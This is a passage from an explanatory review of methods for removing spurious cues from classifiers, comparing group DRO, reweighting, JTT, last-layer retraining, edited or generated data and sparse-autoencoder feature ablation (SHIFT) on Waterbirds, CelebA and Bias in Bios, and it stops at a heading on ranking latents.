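# Removing spurious cues from classifiers: interpretable-feature ablation compared with group labels, reweighting, edited data and simple probes

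## What is a spurious cue, and how is its repair measured?

A spurious cue is an input property that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but is not what the task is about. Researchers have studied reliance on such cues under names including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects some well-known cases. One image classifier predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another predicted "wolf" from snow in the background. A pneumonia detector relied on markers that hospitals leave on their X-rays, which worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

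Repairing such a classifier means changing it, or how it learns, so that its predictions stop depending on the cue. The many ways to do this differ a lot in what a person has to know beforehand.

### Professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their online biographies, using a small language model, Pythia-70M, to process the text. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Training data in which the cue (here, gender) and the label always agree is called an ambiguous set. They tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

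Marks and colleagues wanted a classifier that predicted profession, but theirs mostly predicted gender. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, where guessing at random would get 50%. If you read its "professor" as "man" and its "nurse" as "woman", it got the gender right 87.4% of the time.

The profession and gender scores together determine the classifier's accuracy on the two familiar kinds of person, *a*, and on the two unfamiliar kinds (female professors and male nurses), *c*. The profession score is (*a* + *c*)/2 = 61.9. On the unfamiliar kinds, a prediction that gets the profession wrong matches the person's gender, so the gender score is (*a* + 100 − *c*)/2 = 87.4. Solving the two equations gives *a* ≈ 99.3 and *c* ≈ 24.5, so the classifier was almost perfect on the familiar kinds and wrong about three times in four on the unfamiliar ones. For comparison, a classifier that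 Marks and colleagues trained on the balanced set, called an oracle, scored 93.0% on profession and 49.4% on gender.

Nothing malfunctioned here. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible:

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

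The cue does not appear in that formula. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that when cue and label correlate strongly and the cue is easier to learn, a model trained this way will favour the cue. The problem is worse on the ambiguous set, where a perfect gender rule and a perfect profession rule make exactly the same predictions. No amount of such data can distinguish the two rules, so a person has to supply the missing information.

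Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that does not really predict the label, and whose correlation with the label tends to break when the data change. Marks and colleagues focus instead on whether a signal is intended, however well it predicts the label. This second definition seems to fit the ambiguous set better, since gender predicts the label perfectly there.

### Three accuracies

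A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the cue, such as male nurses. Two labels and two cue values make four groups. A group label is an annotation of an example's cue value. Together with the ordinary label, it determines which group the example belongs to.

Suppose a classifier faces 1,000 biographies in which, as in its training data, most professors are men and most nurses are women. These numbers are invented:

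| Group | Examples | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male professors | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Female nurses | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Female professors | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Male nurses | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Average accuracy counts every example once: 970 of 1,000, or 97%. Average group accuracy counts every group once, so it is the mean of the last column, 79%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in that column, 30%. With Acc_g for the accuracy on group *g* and |G| for the number of groups:

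$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg group}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\text{Acc}_g \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g \in G}\text{Acc}_g$$

Anyone who saw only the 97% would deploy this classifier. The 79% is also a bit misleading, since a classifier that is mediocre on every group could get the same score. This is why most papers on the subject report worst-group accuracy first. However, Ye and colleagues note that many methods raise worst-group accuracy by giving up some average accuracy. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the classifier is for.

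Papers calculate average accuracy in at least three ways, which could give three different results for the same classifier. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses "average test accuracy" for the mean over groups. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, use "average accuracy" for the mean over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measure accuracy for each group and then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the training data.

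### The standard tests

Three datasets come up again and again. Two of them contain images, and Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, give the exact size of every group:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
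| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the spurious cue. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background, so a rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

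When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this data in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. The average hides the failure because it is weighted by each group's share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set. Misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 points. Checking the network's training errors would not have revealed the problem either, since it classified the *training* images correctly in all four groups. It had probably memorised the unusual cases without learning anything from them that applied to new birds.

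In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious cue. The correlation is different here in that gender is strong evidence that a man isn't blond but a poor guide to a woman's hair colour. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, which works out to 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set.

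Because CelebA's worst group has only 180 images, a score like 41.1% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. A two-point lead on that group in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Both datasets are still in regular use; *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), for example, tests its repair on them. A model can also fail on Waterbirds without training on it. Wu and Cai had CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, sort the birds with no further training. It scored 84.4% on average but 45.3% on the worst group, so it must have learned the association between birds and backgrounds during its earlier training.

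The professor and nurse examples come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a text dataset of 397,340 English biographies gathered from the web, covering 28 occupations. Professors are the largest class, with 118,400 biographies. The first sentence of each biography names the occupation ("Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), so De-Arteaga and colleagues removed it. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest, which in Lee's case includes where she graduated and her experience in patient support and diabetes. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, which limits it to two values. They also made a "scrubbed" version without first names, gendered pronouns or titles such as "Mrs".

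Experimenters usually pick two of the 28 occupations and set the correlation themselves. They can therefore build an ambiguous set, in which no example contradicts the cue. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier on such a set. Neither image dataset is ambiguous. Waterbirds, for example, has 240 training images that contradict the cue.

### Looking inside the classifier

A neural network turns its input into a series of long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on those activations, leaving the network unchanged. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "nurse" if the total is above zero and "professor" if it is below. Probes work well because a linear classifier can extract much of what a language model represents, such as a word's part of speech. But like any other classifier, a probe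 can pick up a spurious cue. One test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for the tool described next, starts from a probe that has learned both profession and gender.

To remove gender from a classifier, you first have to find it. It is hard to find in individual neurons, the single numbers in the list, because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to get around this problem. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

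It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation *x* and computes a strength f_i for every entry in the dictionary, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction v_i by its strength and adds up the results. In the notation of Marks and colleagues:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *b* is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture. Each entry is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). Training reduces the error and penalizes large strengths, which keeps most of them at zero; some newer designs instead keep only the *K* largest. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers, and their SAEs still left 1% to 15% of the variance in the error term.

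*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that an SAE needs only unlabelled activations, so no one has to specify in advance which features it should find. Afterwards a person, or another language model, names a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Peng and colleagues list examples such as "Byzantine Empire", "climate change or global warming" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn". These names are guesses about what a latent responds to, and their accuracy varies.

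Ablation means setting a latent, neuron or direction to zero, or to its mean, so that later computation cannot use it. A toy example shows what it does. Take an activation of only two numbers, for the biography of a female professor, and suppose that two latents are active. "Academic vocabulary" has direction (1, 0) and strength 2. "Female pronouns" has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 3. The constant is zero and the error is (0.2, −0.1). The activation is then

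2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, −0.1) = (4.0, 2.3).

If the probe's weights are −1 and 3, with no constant, its score is −4.0 + 6.9 = 2.9. This is above zero, so the probe wrongly predicts "nurse". Setting the strength of "female pronouns" to zero changes the activation to (2.2, −0.1). With the same weights, the score falls to −2.2 − 0.3 = −2.5, and the probe predicts "professor".

Even after ablation, the probe in this example can still use any trace of gender in the error term or in latents that nobody switched off. Karvonen and colleagues use zero-ablation to test SAEs because it removes a concept's influence completely only if you have found all the latents that represent it.

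The choice between zero and the mean can also change the prediction. If "female pronouns" has an average strength of 1.5 across all biographies, setting it to 1.5 gives our professor a score of 0.2, and the classifier again labels her a nurse. Either choice stops this latent from distinguishing men from women, but the two choices leave each person's score at different distances from the cut-off.

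### The repairs to be compared

The best-known repairs use group labels. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced for large neural networks, trains the classifier to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Simpler related methods give more weight to examples from rare groups. Other repairs edit the training data, for example by deleting gendered words from biographies, discarding examples until the groups are equal in size, or creating new examples, as Luo and colleagues do with an image generator.

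Simple probing fits a new linear classifier on the network's activations, preferably using a small balanced set, without changing the network or its original training data. Feature-level repair removes or penalises internal features identified with the cue. The main example here is SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues tried on their professor-and-nurse classifier. They looked through the SAE latents that the classifier was using and ablated those they judged irrelevant to the task.

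## How do reweighting, group labels and edited data repair a classifier?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. The oldest repairs change that average, some by giving rare groups more weight and others by adding examples in which the spurious cue and the label disagree. None of them requires interpreting what the network has learned.

### Balancing the groups

The simplest repair is to sample training examples so that every group appears equally often. One pass through Waterbirds draws 4,795 images, about 1,199 from each of the four groups. Each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times per pass, and each image of a landbird on land appears about once every three passes. Multiplying each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share has the same effect on average. A cruder version discards images until every group is as small as the smallest,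 which would leave 224 of the 4,795 images.

Balancing works well on the image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. (The starting figures are higher than the 60.0% and 41.1% of their first experiment because here they chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy.) Balancing didn't help on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious cue is words such as "never". Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8% with balancing and 66.4% with ordinary training. Balancing sets its weights by group size alone, and small groups aren't always hard to classify.

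### Group DRO

Group DRO sets the weights by loss instead. It looks for the parameters that make the worst group's average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g \in G} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group *g*. The obvious way to do this is to train on whichever group is worst at the moment, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable. Their own algorithm changes the emphasis gradually. It gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats two steps. The first step raises the weights of groups with high loss:

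$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \exp(\eta L_{g'})}$$

L_g is the group's current loss, and η is a step size, 0.01 by default. The second step adjusts the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose that all four weights start at 25% and that the losses are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Group | Loss | Weight after 1 update | Weight after 100 updates |
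| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 24.9% | 11.9% |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 25.1% | 26.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 25.2% | 48.4% |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 24.9% | 13.2% |

For waterbirds on land, the first update multiplies the weight of 0.25 by exp(0.01 × 1.5) = 1.0151. Dividing by the sum over all groups, 1.0068, gives 0.252. These small changes compound over many updates. If the losses stayed the same for 500 updates, waterbirds on land would have 95% of the weight. In real training, the extra weight lowers the group's loss, and weight can then shift to other groups.

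The losses are a poor guide for setting weights at the start of training, when the network has learned nothing about the task. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) therefore keeps the weights equal for the first two passes through the data. Skipping this warm-up lowered the score on Waterbirds by about 4.8 points.

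Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights gives the same result as group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them. In the paper's counterexample with two data points, every choice of weights leads to a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points, even though another solution has a loss of at most 0.6 on both.

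### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training image, which brings even the worst group's loss close to zero and leaves group DRO with almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, where group DRO and ordinary training, both with standard settings, got 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

Their remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They tried two ways of doing so. One was a much stronger penalty on large parameters: they added λ‖θ‖² to the loss and raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and to 1.0 on Waterbirds. The other was to stop training after a single pass through the data. Worst-group test accuracy changed as follows:

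| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard penalty, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass only | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse. A network that cannot fit every training example must get some wrong, and errors on the rare ones add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

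Small groups still have a larger gap between training and test accuracy than big ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size. With *C* = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the smaller group counts as the worst even when its original loss is a little lower. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

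After a search over all these settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, 3.4 and 5.6 points more than balancing. Based on the standard errors in the paper, the Waterbirds lead is about twice its own standard error and the CelebA lead about one and a half times, so group DRO is probably better than balancing on both datasets, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The evidence is clearer on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7% and balancing reached 64.8%.

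Group DRO also helps when the groups are somewhat wrong. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Training twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaced those labels with the classifier's own mistakes. The method, JTT, briefly trains a classifier in the ordinary way and collects the training examples it gets wrong into an error set. It then trains a second classifier on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated many times. The hope is that a briefly trained classifier relies on the cue, so its mistakes are mostly examples in which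 the cue misleads.

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues trained the first model for 60 passes and repeated each mistake 100 times. They report how often each group appears in the error set, and from those rates one can work out roughly what the second model trained on:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images in the second run | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
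| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |

For example, the count for waterbirds on land is 49 × 100 for the images the first model got wrong, plus 7 for those it got right.

Over half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, even though the background predicts the right label for them. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds on any background are rare in the data. Even so, the second run removes most of the correlation between background and bird type. In the original data, waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water and 2% of the birds on land. In the second run, they make up 68% and 56%.

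JTT's second model reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. Two further tests suggest that JTT works as a rough form of group balancing, and that the particular images chosen from each group hardly matter. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, but by 6 points when they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set.

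JTT is sensitive to the length of its first training run. If the run is too short, the network's mistakes are uninformative, and if it is too long, the network memorises the training set and makes no mistakes to collect. Liu and colleagues chose the length by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose it by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training.

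### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, is based on the idea that the network may already have learned the features it needs. As Luo and colleagues describe it, DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and replaces that layer with a new one. The new layer is trained from scratch on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group, usually taken from validation data with group labels. Because the last layer is a linear classifier, DFR is a linear probe trained on balanced data and used as the final classifier.

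It takes little compute, yet Yadav and colleagues list it at 92.3% on Waterbirds, against 91.6% for group DRO. This suggests that an ordinary network has learned a good deal about birds, but that its last layer puts too much weight on the background.

However, a new last layer can only reweight the features it receives. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that in many image networks those features already mix the object with its background. These networks compute features at each location in the image and then average them over all locations, which combines the bird and the background even though they are in different places.

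Chew and Wang measured the mixing with images made of two halves, a photograph that determines the label and a handwritten digit that serves as the cue. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in an ordinary network and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% in a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so a fair amount of the cue's influence survived DFR. Chew and Wang then replaced the averaging with a small module that learns which locations to attend to and retrained it together with the last layer, which raised the photograph's share to 95.2%.

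Retraining the last layer also fails if the network never learned the real feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues, including a colour tint and a border. Each cue was easier to learn than the animals. Retraining the whole network on images with randomised cues gave 71.3% accuracy on the worst group, while retraining only the last layer on such images gave 19.0%. The gap was much smaller on photographs of birds with a network pretrained on a large general image collection, where retraining the last layer gave 95.7% and retraining the whole network gave 98.2%. Most Waterbirds and CelebA experiments also use pretrained networks of this kind, which probably makes DFR look more effective than it would be without pretraining.

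### Editing text and generating images

All the methods so far reuse existing examples. The ambiguous set contains no biographies of male nurses to give more weight to, so someone has to find or create them.

Counterfactual augmentation, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton described in 2020, is one way to make edited examples for text. People rewrite a document just enough to change its label. For example, the invented biography "He teaches chemistry at a state university and has published forty papers" might become "He works on a surgical ward at a state hospital and has published forty papers." The pronoun now appears with both labels, so it no longer helps the classifier. Another option is to keep the job and change "he" to "she", or to delete the gendered words.

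The example also shows the problem that Joshi and He raised in 2022. The rewriter changed the workplace but left the forty papers, which are real evidence that somebody is a professor. Since the papers now also appear with both labels, the classifier learns to ignore them. Minimal edits are attractive because they isolate one difference, but edits that change only a few of the relevant features can teach a classifier to ignore the others. It may then do no better, or even worse, on new data.

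For images, generative models can do the editing. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, replace the bird and keep the background. Their method has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and pick the images of each class on which its loss is lowest. Nearly all of these come from the common groups, such as landbirds on land.
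2. Learn an artificial word for each class, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce birds of that class.
3. Use a segmentation model to mark the bird in each picked image.
4. Have the generator fill the marked area with a bird of the other class. A landbird on land becomes a waterbird on land.
5. Discard bad images. If the ordinary classifier is still as confident in the old class as it is on typical images of that class, the edit probably failed. The method also discards images in which the new bird contributes little to the change in the classifier's prediction.
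6. Retrain the classifier on the old and new images together.

Yadav and colleagues instead keep the bird and use a generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. Adding these images and training with group DRO gave 89.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, below the 91.6% they list for group DRO without generated images. Adding an earlier stage, which trained the network to produce similar activations for the same bird on different backgrounds, raised this to 92.5%. That is no real improvement on the 92.3% they list for DFR, since both figures vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs.

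Generated images are more useful when group labels are unavailable. Luo and colleagues cluster the images of each class by visual similarity and treat the clusters as groups. They generate as many new images as there are real ones, with more for the rare clusters, and train on the real and generated images together in the ordinary way. They then retrain the last layer, as in DFR, on a balanced set of only generated images. This method reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

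Image generators can supply labels as well as images. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one to separate each image into concepts. They assume the concepts that most influence a biased classifier are the likely cue, label every image by those concepts, and use the labels for group DRO.

### When edits miss a cue or damage the label

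If edits randomised every cue and changed nothing else, the cues would not help a classifier trained on the edited data predict the label. Alavi's November 2026 paper analyses what happens when the edits cover only some cues, and when the automatic check on the edits makes mistakes.

The analysis uses a simple linear model in which the real feature and each cue count as evidence for a label. The strength of each depends on how often it agrees with the label in the training data. In one version of the model, a feature that agrees with probability ρ has strength ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). For example, if the background agrees 95% of the time, a watermark 90% and the bird itself 92%, their strengths are 2.9, 2.2 and 2.4. The 95% and 90% come from one of Alavi's experiments, and the 92% is invented. The classifier labels an example correctly when the total strength of the evidence for the correct label is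 greater than the total against it.

If a bird is on the wrong background but its watermark happens to match its label, the votes are 2.4 + 2.2 − 2.9 = 1.7, and the classifier is right. If someone then edits the training data to randomise the watermark, the classifier learns to ignore it, the total falls to 2.4 − 2.9 = −0.5, and the classifier gets this bird wrong. Removing one cue has hurt a group that the cue had been helping by accident, which earlier researchers called the Whac-a-Mole effect. In the worst group, where both cues mislead, the total still rises from −2.7 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in particular groups.

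Edits don't always have to cover every spurious cue. If they randomise only the background, the worst case is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2, and the classifier still gets every group right.

Such a thin margin leaves little room for bad edits, though. Suppose that a fraction δ of the accepted edits changed the bird but kept the old label. With two equally common classes, the classifier still gets every group right as long as δ stays below

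$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

where *p* is how often the real feature agrees with the label, *R* is the total strength of the cues that the edits do not cover, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a strength back into a probability. In the example with only the background covered, this is (0.92 − 0.90)/0.84, or about 2%. With both cues covered it is (0.92 − 0.50)/0.84 = 50%.

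In the model, a single bad edit can also be enough to ruin a classifier trained on ambiguous data, if a cue the edits don't cover always agrees with the label and the classifier fits every example. Such an edit shows the wrong bird with the old label, so the cue still explains every label but the bird no longer does. In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero. Regularisation restored some tolerance to bad edits.

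Real networks behaved much like the model, though less sharply. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious cue and fine-tuned a standard image network on the result. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training, 85.8% with randomised watermarks, 93.4% with randomised backgrounds and 98.2% with both. Randomising the watermarks lowered accuracy on birds whose background alone was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%, another instance of the Whac-a-Mole effect. When only the backgrounds were randomised, making 5% of the edits bad cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% bad edits for this case. A correction for the rarity of waterbirds, worked out afterwards, lowered that figure to 3%.

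Those edits were exact, because Alavi assembled the images from separate birds and backgrounds. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, ordinary training gave 74.1%, generated edits 80.0% and exact edits 94.0%. On CelebA, generated edits did not help (42.8%, against 44.8% for ordinary training). The generator rarely damaged the bird, but across the bird and car datasets only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. Exact edits beat every method that uses group labels on Waterbirds, but they require a cut-out of the object in every training image, which few practitioners will have.

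### The scores, and why they disagree

The original scores for these methods, from 2019 to 2021, are out of date. Newer papers rerun the methods or copy scores from elsewhere, and their figures disagree. The table below gives worst-group accuracies, in per cent, from four of these papers: Yadav and colleagues (2026); Alavi (2026); Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), *BiasFlow*; and Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*.

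| Dataset | Method | Original papers | Park and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Alavi | Yadav and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 63.7 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| Waterbirds | Balancing | 88.0 | 77.7 | – | – | – |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 91.4 | 78.6 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 91.6 |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7 | – | 80.8 | 80.6 | – |
| Waterbirds | DFR | – | – | 91.3 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
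| CelebA | Ordinary training | 47.8 | 62.6 | 49.1 | 44.8 | – |
| CelebA | Balancing | 83.3 | 87.4 | – | – | – |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.9 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.6 | – |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1 | – | 80.2 | 49.8 | – |
| CelebA | DFR | – | – | 81.3 | 89.9 | – |

Reported results for group DRO on Waterbirds range from 78.6% to 91.6%. Sagawa and colleagues' own results cover most of this range, from 76.9% with weak regularisation to 91.4% with everything tuned, so "group DRO" in a table could refer to any of several quite different training runs.

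The choice of when to stop training seems to explain much of the difference. Deng and colleagues list the same Waterbirds penalty, learning rate and 300 passes through the data as Sagawa and colleagues' weakly regularised run, but they got 88.8% where the earlier run got 76.9%. This is probably because they kept the version of the network that did best on the worst group of the validation set, which has much the same effect as stopping early. Alavi, who got 86.3%, used the final version for every method. The original paper's 91.4% also includes the adjustment for group size, which others may leave out.

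The lowest group DRO figure, 78.6%, is one that Park and colleagues took from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Balancing got only 77.7% in that benchmark, ten points less than in the original paper, so something in the benchmark's training procedure probably lowered both scores. Park and colleagues' own method, which discourages the classifier from using the directions in which groups of the same class differ, scored 91.2% on Waterbirds. This is 12.6 points better than group DRO in their table, but no better than group DRO in the original paper.

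On CelebA, the four group DRO scores lie within 1.4 points of each other. The smallest training group there has 1,387 images rather than 56, which may make the result less sensitive to such choices. JTT varies much more on CelebA, scoring 80.2% in one rerun and 49.8% in another. Liu and colleagues got 40.6% with badly chosen settings, so Alavi's low figure may reflect the settings more than the method. Other reweighting methods have the same problem. Deng and colleagues got 55.9% on CelebA with Learning from Failure, whose published score is 77.2%.

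DFR gives the most consistent results of these methods on Waterbirds, at 91% to 92% in all three papers, and group DRO gives the most consistent results on CelebA. A new repair method should beat both when run in the same code and tuned with equal effort.

### A good score on a backbone that still encodes the cue

Worst-group accuracy measures the finished classifier's performance, so in October 2026 Deng and colleagues examined what the rest of the network still contains. They trained a smaller image network on CelebA with group DRO, reaching 86.3% worst-group accuracy, then froze the backbone (everything below the last layer) and trained new last layers on it.

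A new last layer trained on the usual biased data got 40.7% accuracy on the worst group with the group DRO backbone and 40.0% with the backbone of an ordinarily trained network. By this test, group DRO had almost no effect on the backbone. A linear probe could also tell men from women with 92.5% accuracy from the group DRO backbone's activations, compared with about 61% for always answering "woman".

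When Deng and colleagues instead trained the new last layers on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was between about 79% and 84% for all the backbones they tried. These networks therefore contain information about both hair colour and gender, and the data used to train the last layer largely determine which one the classifier relies on.

Deng and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that gender information is present in the group DRO classifier, and that the failure of a new last layer shows what that new layer learned. Neither result shows whether the original last layer used gender. The same caution applies to DFR, which leaves the backbone unchanged by design and still scores well.

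Deng and colleagues also tried to change the backbone by adding a training penalty on the distance between the average activations of men and women with the same hair colour. This simple feature-level repair uses the same group labels as group DRO. Combined with group DRO, it raised the score of a new last layer trained on biased data from 40.7% to 64.1% and cut the gender probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2%. The classifier's own worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 88.0%, about as much as it varies between runs. The penalty is therefore useful mainly to someone who will reuse the backbone and train on biased data again.

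## How does removing sparse-autoencoder features repair a classifier?

Unlike the repairs described so far, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) needs no examples, found or made, in which the cue and the label disagree. Marks and colleagues designed it for the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses. A person supplies the information missing from that data by inspecting what the classifier uses inside the network and deciding which parts are irrelevant to the task.

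The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the ambiguous set.
2. Estimate how much each SAE latent affects the classifier's performance on that set, and list the latents that matter most.
3. Have a person read the list and mark the latents that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Ablate the marked latents.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous set with those latents still ablated.

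### Training the biased classifier

Marks and colleagues used two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's much larger Gemma-2-2B. They ran each biography through each model, averaged the activations at one layer over all the words, and trained a linear probe, here called the classification head, on the averages.

The averages contain plenty of evidence about both profession and gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* (2025) reprints one nurse's biography that lists the jobs "Staff Nurse" and "Nurse Manager", refers to her as "she" or "her" five times, and calls her a mother of two.

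For Pythia, Marks and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on held-out ambiguous data. For Gemma, many layers did equally well on that measure, so they used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the biased classifier generalised worst, to leave as much room for improvement as possible. Gemma's starting score of 18.2% on the worst group is therefore partly a result of this choice.

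### Ranking the latents

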